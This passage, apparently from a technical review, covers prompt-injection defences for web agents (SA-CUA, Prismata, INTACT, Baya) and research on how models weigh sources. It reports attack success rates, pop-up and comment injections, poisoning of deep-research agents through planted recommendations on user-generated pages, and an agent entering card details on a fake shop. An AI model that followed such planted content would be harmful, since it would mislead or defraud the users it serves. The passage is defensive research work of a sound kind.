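The 86.2% may be optimistic because Seip and colleagues developed the checks using the kinds of task in their own test. The last row is a better guide to everyday use. In that row, SA-CUA completed little more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Some tasks depend on facts that only an untrusted person has supplied. For example, if a user wants to buy a laptop that meets some condition, often only the seller's description shows whether it does. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent in tests with GPT-5.6-Luna, even when the software reused earlier computation.

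### Restricting what each element can do

Prismata lets the agent read untrusted text when a task requires it and restricts the agent's actions instead. It judges every element in two ways. One judgement depends on whether the user's task needs the element, and the other on who owns the content. The element gets the lower of the two permissions:

permission(*e*) = min(permission from the task, permission from the owner).

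Suppose the user asks for a summary of readers' reactions to the bridge. The agent needs the comments, but readers wrote them, so it may read them but not click anything inside them. Prismata also disables the site's own "Delete account" button, because the agent doesn't need it for this task. A program checks every action against these permissions before the browser carries it out.

Villa and colleagues tested three kinds of malicious pop-up on an agent running GPT-5.4-mini. Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, Prismata lowered that share from 29.9% to 26.6%, a drop of about one ninth.

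All three main attacks were pop-ups, which few tasks require, so Prismata could usually remove them or make them unclickable. A comment that the agent has to read is harder to defend against. A second security test used other attacks, but the unprotected agent fell for only one of 42, so the test provides little evidence about Prismata's effect.

INTACT limits which steps a piece of text can influence. Its planner receives the user's request, a log of the steps so far, and the text of only one element at a time, so an advertisement can influence only the steps that involve it. A program then checks that the element can do what the step requires. If text in a plain heading leads the model to try clicking the heading, the program rejects the click because plain headings don't respond to clicks. INTACT also asks the user before any step on a third party's element.

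Iqbal put attacks into 1,091 real pages. A conventional planner that reads the whole page let through 73.1% of them, while INTACT's planner let through 12.8%. Every attack that got through INTACT's planner led, at most, to a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks because it considers elements separately.

Dana's comment shows a gap in this protection. INTACT attributes the comment to the site, so it might follow a link in the comment without asking the user. The comment still can't affect a step on another element, such as the site's payment form.

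### When people stop reading consent requests

Consent requests work only if users read them. Seip and colleagues point to research on security fatigue, in which people who see many warnings begin to approve them automatically. If INTACT's users approved every malicious request, 12.8% of the attacks in Iqbal's test would succeed, still well below the conventional planner's 73.1%. If they approved a quarter of the requests, about 3% would succeed (0.128 × 0.25).

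Iqbal replies that the harness can use its record of each element to ask the user about only the riskiest steps. But an element recorded as third-party isn't always a risk, because it may come from another of the site's own domains or from the supplier of a cookie dialog. Asking about such elements would rarely warn users of anything and could teach them to click "yes". The harness would avoid many of these requests if it recognised a company's other domains and the common suppliers of cookie dialogs.

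SA-CUA prompts the user for help only before a task begins. If a request is too vague to check values against, the user has to make it more specific. This avoids repeated interruptions, but the agent fails when it finds a value it can't check, even if the user would have confirmed it.

### Planning before reading

An agent can also settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya that works in three steps:

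1. Before anyone gives Baya a task, the researchers prepare a documented list of the operations each website offers, such as searching for a product or posting a comment.
2. A model turns the user's request into a Python program that uses these operations. It can test the program on made-up data but can't see the live site.
3. A separate system runs the program on the site. If the program fails, the model receives only limited error information, so the page can't use error messages to pass on instructions.

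Text from the page can fill in the program's variables or determine which branch runs, but it can't add an operation. For the cycling club, the program might have two branches, one that emails the club and one that does nothing. A false "yes" could still cause the program to send the wrong date, but no comment could make it email somebody else. With masking, the planner chooses its next step after it receives each answer, so the possible consequences aren't fixed in advance. Chow and colleagues' security goal doesn't cover false values.

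Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent. An ordinary agent that could use website operations as well as the browser is a fairer comparison, and it completed 66.7%. In a security test, attacks succeeded against that agent 16.2% of the time and never against Baya. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the same agent.

CaMeL-CUA also plans first, but it did very badly in the SA-CUA tests. The difference is probably due to Baya's list of operations, which specifies in advance what each one does. CaMeL-CUA has to predict what will be on the screen, and it often failed by trying to click a link that wasn't clickable. The list is also Baya's main weakness, because the researchers wrote it by hand for each site.

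### When the site is dishonest

All five methods assume that the site's operator is honest. On a fake shop, the operator writes the product descriptions, the buttons and the payment page, so masking would treat the whole shop as trusted.

Nikolić and colleagues reply that visiting a malicious site is dangerous with or without masking, because the page can do harm as soon as it loads. They suggest that browsers or users keep a list of trusted sites, and note that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains. Their first point is only partly convincing, because a person who opens a fake shop usually loses nothing until they enter their card details. An agent may enter them within seconds, as Comet did in the fake Walmart test. The list is a better answer, but it helps an agent little on the many small sites outside it, which could well include the local news site in the example.

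Even on an honest site, "trusted" means only that the text is assumed to contain no attack, not that the site may direct the agent. For example, masking would let the planner read the subscription offer in the news site's own banner, but an agent looking up a date should ignore it.

### Lending a page limited authority

Users sometimes want an agent to follow a page's instructions, for instance to install software or renew a parking permit. Strict defences handle such requests poorly. SA-CUA sends "follow the instructions on screen" back to the user as too vague. Baya can't open an email from the user's boss and do whatever it requires, because Baya writes its program before reading the email that determines the necessary operations.

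Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no task of this kind in WebArena. This is weak evidence about how often people want such tasks done, because benchmark designers need tasks with a clear goal that a program can check.

OpenAI's rules allow a user to delegate authority to a page, but no more than the user has, because the developer's instructions and OpenAI's own rules still outrank the user's. Within that limit, Hardy's capabilities suggest that the user could keep the delegation small by specifying the permitted action along with the permission. The grant could state which speaker it covers, which actions it permits, what information the agent may hand over, and when it ends.

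Suppose the user says, "Follow the site's directions to sign me up for traffic alerts, with my work email." The speaker is the site, the action is to complete the sign-up form, the information is the work email address, and the permission ends when the site confirms the subscription. The harness would then follow an instruction only if its speaker chain ends with the site and the action falls within the grant:

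| Instruction on the page | Chain | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The form asks for an email address | site | Enter the work address |
| The form asks for a phone number | site | Ask the user, because the grant doesn't cover it |
| The sponsored paragraph recommends installing an app | site, advertiser | Ignore it |
| Dana's comment recommends a different sign-up page | site, Dana | Ignore it |
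| An unlabelled paragraph asks for a payment | site, unknown | Ignore it, and tell the user |

Accurate labels matter more here than under the default rule. If the harness attributed the sponsored paragraph to the site, the advertiser would get some of the authority the user meant to give the site.

None of the five systems accepts a grant in this form, but some have parts of it. When SA-CUA finds a command on a page that the task requires, it splits the command into components. The program must fit the kind of action the planner requested, and every value must pass its own check. The agent can therefore follow a page's installation instructions to install the package the user wanted, but not to delete the user's files. Nikolić and colleagues suggest a mode in which the agent may read an untrusted element but can't leave the page afterwards. This resembles Biba's low-water mark policy, but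 the user can approve an exception if the agent gets stuck.

A grant also needs a rule about whether a site can pass its authority to another site. The news site's directions might send the agent to a partner company's page to finish the sign-up. MITRE described a similar weakness in access lists, which record who may use a file. Anyone allowed to change the list can add other people, so the file's owner has to trust them not to. A grant to the news site should therefore not cover the partner's page until the user agrees to extend it.

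## How much to believe each speaker

Credibility is how much a speaker's statement should change what the model believes, and it is separate from the authority to give instructions. The user who asks when the bridge reopens can direct the agent but may know nothing about the bridge. Dana may walk past the works every day, so Dana's comment could contain the only correct date on the page, even though Dana has no authority to direct the agent.

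A speaker's credibility also depends on the subject. A pharmacy's website is normally the best source for the pharmacy's opening hours, but its claim that a supplement cures insomnia needs support from other sources. The news site's staff know whether they edited a headline, but the *Gazette* may be their only source for when the bridge reopens.

### A rule for weighing statements

Kawada and Kellis describe how a rational reader would update on a source's statement, using Bayes' rule. Let *r* be the source's reliability, the probability that its answer is right. Suppose there are *n* possible answers, and a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the wrong ones. The statement then multiplies the odds of the stated answer against any other answer by

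*r*(*n* − 1) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose the bridge could reopen on any of five dates, all equally likely at first. The article, with a reliability of 0.9, says 12 May. An anonymous reply, with a reliability of 0.4, says 14 May. If the two are independent, the reader can multiply the probabilities of the two statements for each possible date and divide by the total:

| True date | Probability that the article says 12 May | Probability that the reply says 14 May | Product | Result |
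|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0.9 | 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 | 0.135 | 86.4% |
| 14 May | 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.010 | 6.4% |
| Each of the other three | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.00375 | 2.4% |

Based on the article alone, 12 May would have a probability of 90% and 14 May 2.5%. The reply therefore provides some evidence. Its writer is wrong more often than right, but still does better than a random guess among five dates, which would be right only 20% of the time.

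If the site verifies that the reporter wrote the reply, the reply's reliability might rise to 0.95. The probability of 14 May is then about 66%, and the probability of 12 May falls to 31%.

Between these two cases, the reply's reliability depends on how likely it is that the reporter wrote it. If that probability is *q*, and a stranger would be right 26% of the time, then

*r* = 0.95*q* + 0.26(1 − *q*).

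Setting *q* = 0.2 gives the original 0.4. For 14 May to become more likely than 12 May, the reply has to be more reliable than the article, which requires *q* to be above about 93%. A similar writing style is far from enough, since it raised this probability only to 46% in an earlier example.

### Copies and corrections

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the sources are independent. The example page is a republication, so a model that also finds the original on the *Gazette*'s site has two articles that give the date as 12 May. If it treats them as independent, the probability of 12 May rises to 94%, even with the reporter's verified correction. But one article is a copy of the other, so the probability should stay at 31%. Dana's quotation of the sentence isn't evidence for 12 May either, because Dana quotes it only to dispute it.

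Corrections have the opposite effect. The 66% figure was calculated as if the article and the reporter's reply were independent reports that happen to disagree. But a reporter who posts a correction knows what the article says and has a reason to withdraw it. If 95% of such corrections are right, the probability that the date is 14 May should be 95%.

Even a weak comment can be useful if it independently agrees with another source. Suppose the model checks the council's website, which has a reliability of 0.95, and finds 14 May there. Weighing the website against the article alone gives 14 May a probability of 66%. Adding the anonymous reply raises this to 84%, unless the commenter copied the date from the council.

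Different errors are also rarely equally likely. A hurried writer is more likely to turn 12 May into 21 May than into 17 May, so "21 May" is weaker evidence against 12 May than the formula implies. Kawada and Kellis's general rule accounts for this by using the probability of the particular error.

### How much weight models give their own answers

Kawada and Kellis measured how far models depart from the rule. They recorded how probable a model found each answer to an arithmetic problem, then showed it a proposed answer and measured how those probabilities changed. A rational reader would give the original odds a weight of 1 and add the new evidence. The nine models gave the original odds a weight of 0.20 to 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, for example, odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, before the new evidence is added.

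This weight was 0.30 to 0.85 when the proposed answer was presented as a user's message, but only 0.00 to 0.44 when it was presented as a tool's output, which is how models receive web pages. A model that already has good information may therefore give it up too easily when reading a page.

Asking the model to check a claim before answering may not help. In a test with logic puzzles, Kawada and Kellis had twelve models judge invalid solutions separately. When the same solutions later appeared as suggestions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. A model could likewise rate span 7 as unreliable and still answer "14 May".

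A model can't work out when a council will reopen a bridge the way it can work out a sum, so it has little knowledge of its own to discount. How it treats different sources therefore matters more for questions like this than for arithmetic.

### Institutions and familiar names

In 2024, Wan and colleagues studied how features of evidence, such as its relevance and style, affect whether models are likely to accept it, but they didn't study the effect of its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did so in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and credited the tables to invented sources. The models generally favoured tables credited to government agencies, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last.

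That order is a sensible starting point if nothing else is known about the sources. It is less useful for choosing between two newspapers, where models do badly. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news site gave a different number. They used 132 real sites with published reliability ratings. When two sites were compared, models changed their answers more for the more reliable one at a rate close to chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models did no better than the others, so there is little reason to expect models released after GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the newest in the study, to have improved without specific training.

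Models take the subject into account. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had models choose between papers with equivalent content from different journals and conferences. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) suggests that this judgement can be shallow. Its human participants found meaningless spiritual statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, while most of the models favoured the spiritual leader. When the researchers reworded the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still meaningless, most models switched to the scientist. If models match speakers to vocabulary this way, an impostor could seem more credible by using the right terms.

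A speaker's title can have a similar effect. According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models changed their answers more for human experts than for friends or other models, whether the experts were right or wrong. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more prestigious sources, up to the World Health Organization, made four models slightly more favourable to clearly false claims but less favourable to absolutist ones.

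These preferences can cost users something. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models as agents that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer of the user's requirements, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two:

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Agent chose the worse result (median) |
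|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

Agents chose the same result more often when it was relabelled with a preferred source, so the name itself had an effect. A correct speaker label helps a model weigh a statement, but it could similarly lead the model to accept a weak statement from the *Gazette* or ignore a good one from Dana.

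Prompts have had mixed success in reducing such preferences. Khan and colleagues told models to disregard the source, which mostly failed. Song and colleagues reduced the preference with a prompt that countered preconceptions about sources, and also by supplying details missing from the search results. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that having the model rate a source's reliability before updating helped.

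### Confident wording

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 16 small and medium-sized models false statements in 19 styles. The models accepted a statement more often than average if it was formal, appealed to an authority or was phrased as a command such as "remember that". They accepted it less often than average if it was hedged with "might" or reported as someone's belief. Adding "definitely" had no consistent effect.

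Giving hedged claims less weight is partly reasonable, because a speaker who writes "might" is offering weaker evidence. But a model could then believe a commenter who flatly states that a bridge will reopen on 14 May over a careful reporter who writes that it "might reopen on 12 May", even if the commenter has no better information.

Models also give a statement less weight when it is reported as someone else's. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models estimate the probability of everyday events before and after reading a new piece of information, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, the estimates moved 2 to 9 percentage points less with the second wording. The tests included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang had no correct answer for how much the estimates should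 move, so the results don't show whether the discount was too large or too small. They suggest that a label such as "a commenter said" would affect how much a model believes a statement, even without instructions about credibility.

### Repetition

Under Bayes' rule, a second independent source should count and a copy should not. Schuster and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They set a table from a government agency against a conflicting one from a social media user:

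- When the user's table appeared twice, under the same username, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The repetition shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points.
- When the table appeared once, under the names of two users, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government.

The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text. On the example page, Dana quotes the reporter's sentence, and this repetition could make a model more likely to accept the date that Dana disputes. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

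Kawada and Kellis found that models largely discounted identical repeats of a proposed answer in arithmetic. The task might explain the difference. In arithmetic a model has its own answer, but for an invented person, as for the bridge, it has only the text in front of it. The age of the models can't explain the difference, since both studies included the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

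Repetition also sways a model when the repeated text contains no information. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, added generic praise to reviews of the product that a model had ranked last. The more of its reviews they added praise to, the higher the product rose. Their defence extracts claims about specific features, such as battery life, and merges claims that mean the same thing. This limits the influence of volume, but it can also discard useful information, because 40 independent reports of a failed battery are much stronger evidence than one. A better method would count independent reports and merge only the copies, though only the site may be able to tell whether 40 accounts belong to 40 people.

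### User-generated content in research agents

Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on platforms where users supply the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They also gave the questions to two commercial products, and user-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's product.

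The same pages also came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Someone who can add text to such a page can therefore influence many answers without knowing what users will ask.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation, without changing the live web. They added a short recommendation for an invented business or product to one frequently retrieved page per topic. Agents that received the altered page named the invented item in 38% to 51% of their reports. Across all runs, including those in which the page never came up, the figure was 22% to 37%. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of one agent's reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

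These figures don't apply directly to current products, because an older model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the reports and the researchers chose topics where manipulation could be profitable. But the problem is real. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements forum recognised similar attempts and changed their rules.

The added text only made a recommendation, so a rule against following instructions from web pages wouldn't stop it. Filters that look for unnatural text also failed, because the promotional passages were more fluent than ordinary posts, and a filter would have removed the honest posts first.

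### Should a model ignore comments?

The simplest defence is to block these platforms. When Zhang and colleagues did so for Co-STORM, an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that this small drop understates the loss, because the score depends mostly on how well the model writes, while a block also removes the community's expertise. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't measure it.

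The reasons to discount comments are that anyone can post them, some people profit from posting false ones, and repetition easily sways models. But comments sometimes contain knowledge available nowhere else. A resident may see the barriers still in place on the day the bridge should have reopened, hours before any newspaper reports it. Official sources can also be wrong or have interests of their own. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

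A fixed discount for all comments would handle both kinds badly. It makes more sense to ask how the writer could know, what the writer might gain, and whether the model can check. For four invented comments on the bridge article, that might lead to the following:

| Comment | Main consideration | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| "The barriers were still up at 8 this morning." | First-hand, with little to gain | Report it as a resident's observation |
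| "I wrote this article, the date is 14 May." | Depends on an unverified identity | Look for the date elsewhere |
| "Use this ferry company until it reopens." | The writer may be advertising | Leave it out without independent support |
| "The new joints are already cracking." | Serious, and needs expertise | Check with the council or an engineer |

A comment can be useful even if it is probably wrong. The anonymous reply raises the probability of 14 May only from 2.5% to 6.4%. That shouldn't change the answer, but it is a good reason to check the council's website, which takes a few seconds.

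### Naming the speaker in an answer

An answer should name the person whose words it relies on, because "according to the page" gives Dana and the reporter the same standing. A good answer for the example page would be: "The *Harbour Gazette* reports that the bridge reopens on 12 May. A commenter who claims to be the article's author says 14 May, but I couldn't confirm this." If the site had verified the reply, a good answer would start with the correction: "The bridge reopens on 14 May, according to the article's reporter, who corrected the date in the comments."

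An answer should also count the *Gazette* as one source, however many sites have republished its article. "Several outlets report 12 May" would be misleading if they all copied the same sentence.

Sometimes the answer needs to name more than one speaker in the chain. For example, the model could write "An engineer told the *Gazette* that the old joints had worn through", so the reader knows who made the claim and who reported it. If the model relied on Dana's copy of the reporter's sentence, it should find the original in the article and cite that instead.

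How much of a disagreement the model should include depends on what the user will do with the answer. Someone planning to move a heavy load across the bridge on 13 May needs to know about both dates. But a model can still spread advertising when it names the speaker. "A Reddit user recommends this supplement" may be accurate and still give a promoter the mention they wanted, so the model should leave out such a recommendation unless it finds independent support.
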